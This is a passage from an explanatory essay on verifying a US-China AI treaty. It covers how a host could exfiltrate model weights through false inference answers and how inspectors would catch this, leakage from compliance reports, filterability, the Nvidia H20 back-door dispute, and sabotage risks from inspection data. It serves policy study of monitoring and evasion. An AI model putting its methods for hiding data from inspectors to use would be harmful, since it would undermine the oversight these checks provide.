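A host might instead send out completely false answers and hope that inspectors did not check them. Based on Cankaya and colleagues' figures, a word piece can carry at most about 17 bits, so sending out a one-terabyte model this way would take at least 1.4 percent of one day's output. Inspectors who checked 3,000 random answers a day could expect to pick about 40 of the false ones. Spreading the false answers over more days would not help the host, because inspectors would check answers on each of those days.

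The lowest rate still lets a host send short results. A kilobit holds about 125 characters of text, enough to report which of two secret training methods worked better. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile, and want separate checks on how the chips spend their time.

### Defences that help the other side spy

MIRI's survey estimates that equipment to limit hidden traffic to a few kilobits a second would cost less than 1 percent of what the computers it guards cost. The estimate comes from a three-week research project, and the design still needs a prototype. Some of its measures would also create new risks for an honest host.

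One suggestion is that the inspecting state keep the full sensitivity of its sensors secret, so that a cheating host can't tell which violations they would miss. But the host would then have to accept foreign sensors without knowing what they could detect, and a sensor that can detect a faint forbidden signal might also record something about lawful work. Under Cankaya's plan, the sensors would send only an alarm, and both sides would test samples of them. Thorough testing would probably reveal their sensitivity, so it is hard to see how the inspecting state could keep that secret and still satisfy the host.

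MIRI also suggests taking some of the host's hardware apart, perhaps in the inspecting state's own laboratories. Destroying ten racks of computers would cost tens of millions of dollars, and a random sample that small would probably miss a device hidden in only one rack in a hundred.

Inspectors might also take home technology their country could not make or buy. That would worry the United States more than it would worry a country whose data centres used American chips. Dismantling the racks in the host's country, with both sides watching, would reduce the risk but give inspectors less time to find a well-hidden device.

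### Reports that look harmless on their own

An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use cryptography to verify each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. But even if each result reveals nothing extra, a rival may learn more by combining many results with what it already knows.

Daley warns that a series of simple compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these reports with satellite images, published research, and data on power use and hiring.

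Suppose a company must report when each large training run starts and ends, and whether it stayed under a limit. The two dates take only about 17 bits. An analyst knows from other sources that the site has 100,000 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. If the run lasted 90 days, the analyst can multiply these numbers and get about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a total the company never reported. (The figures are invented.)

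Daley adds that hosts have to consider what future AI systems could infer from the data a rival has stored. Inspectors have a reason to keep old records, since better software may expose violations they missed. Deleting records sooner would protect an honest host but also shorten the time in which a cheating host has to fear discovery.

A system that uses zero-knowledge proofs can still leak information outside the proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying the answers of commercial AI services, lists what its system would still disclose, including model updates, a public log of outages, and the length of a model's hidden reasoning, which these services already report to customers. The design omits a running count of all requests because a customer who saw the count twice could work out how many requests the company had handled in between.

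The design is for companies and their customers, not rival states, but it shows why a leakage budget has to cover the whole service. Updates and outages are the kind of information Daley worries about, and even a flawless proof would not hide them.

#### Filterability

Daley proposes a standard called *filterability*, which requires that the answer about compliance be separable from everything else that monitoring picks up, and that the host be able to check what the inspecting side collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see would not be enough. Engineers would have to test how much the system leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions and combined the answers with outside data.

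An information barrier tries to limit what a single measurement of a warhead reveals, whereas an AI inspection would produce reports for years about a host whose business and technology kept changing. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole inspection system could be filtered when facing a hostile state. Such a system also cannot stop an intelligence service from drawing conclusions from its own satellites.

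### Accusations over Nvidia's chips

A dispute in 2025 gives some idea of how a host might react to foreign monitoring hardware. In May, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require advanced chips to include location verification, so that the United States could detect smuggling to China and other restricted countries. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged "back-door" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

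The regulator did not publish technical evidence with its accusation, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. But Nvidia could not easily prove its denial. Cankaya quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. A government can therefore make this accusation sincerely or as a pretext, and outsiders will have trouble telling which.

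A location check does not have to reveal much. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that completes the round trip within five thousandths must be within 500 kilometres of the server. That may show which country the chip is in without identifying the building. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that could help customers track their chips. Customers have less reason to fear software they choose to install, but smugglers would presumably not install it.

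The dispute is only partial evidence of how China would respond to a treaty. The bill would have imposed an American check on chips going abroad, whereas a treaty could let Chinese engineers examine the equipment and put their own devices in American data centres. The United States might be just as suspicious of those devices. In 2022, its communications regulator stopped approving new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei on national security grounds. Each government has objected to the other's technology for fear of spying, which supports Cankaya's decision not to rely on chips that both sides would have to trust.

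### A map for saboteurs

The Chinese regulator's concern about remote shutdown could apply to an inspection system even if every chip was clean. All of a data centre's traffic would pass through the gateway, so a rigged or broken warden there could cut off the data centre's customers. The host would probably insist on owning the warden and having an emergency bypass. Inspectors would object that the host could also use the bypass to send unrecorded data.

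Inspections could also help an attacker choose where to strike. Satellites can already find a large data centre, but inspectors who want to be sure that no data bypasses the gateway need to know every point where cables and cooling pipes enter the building, and a saboteur could use the same information. Daley adds that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. If a country has 20 large data centres, less than five bits of information is enough to identify the one that matters most to its armed forces.

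Some strategists already discuss using sabotage to restrain rivals. *If you can't trust then verify* contrasts treaty verification with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states would deter each other from seeking a decisive lead in AI by threatening to disable each other's projects. A government that expected its rivals to act on this idea would have good reason to suspect their inspectors of looking for sabotage targets.

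Inspectors could work on one sealed group of chips at a time, with the rest of the site covered. They would learn less about the building, but someone would still have to confirm that the group had no hidden connections. A neutral team could do that and report only the result. The host would then have to trust the team to keep the floor plan secret, perhaps for as long as the building was in use.

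### How capable an adversary should designers expect?

*Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda's (2026) essay with James McKeon on the lessons of nuclear verification, argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The more serious a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to set the worst cases aside. For example, American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike.

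Cankaya makes one worst-case assumption, that both states have the best cyber-attack capabilities in the world. A state could secretly practise on a copy of the inspection system, then try only the attacks that had worked reliably. Equipment that stopped ordinary spies might therefore fail at the first serious attempt. The host also can't take back a leaked secret, which is another reason to be cautious.

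Cankaya's design relies on each state wanting to avoid exposure, and it tolerates some leakage and some undetected cheating. A host that insisted on zero leakage would have to reject every system that gives a verdict, because even one yes-or-no answer could in theory leak one bit of information.

The two positions are closest on how to interpret faults. A few broken parts could end the agreement if the inspecting state treats every mismatch as cheating and the host treats every mismatch as spying. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if states treat every technical fault as a violation, and wants tests beforehand to find out which false alarms are normal. It makes sense to design the equipment on the assumption that the spy is very capable, but to use measured failure rates to interpret faults.

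### Would either side want the limits?

Even if inspections leaked very little, both governments would have to want an agreement. Daley considers a modest one, in which the United States and China continue to develop AI but declare any training run above a certain size. Each would get some warning of the other's progress. This could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last, and if being surprised would harm them more than secrecy would help them. A state that expected its lead to be decisive would not want to warn its rival.

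The warning would also have to arrive in time. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the host has trained and copied the model, the other state can no longer prevent the violation. Earlier warning requires more frequent reports, which reveal more about a laboratory's schedule. States that want early warning may therefore have to accept more leakage than states that only want to catch violations eventually.

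Some objections to AI limits are mainly about cheating. When US Vice President JD Vance was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he answered that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too (quoted in Cankaya et al.). Reliable inspections could address that concern, but they would do less to persuade people who oppose the limits themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins with AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. A government unwilling to limit that power would reject an agreement even if the inspections leaked nothing.
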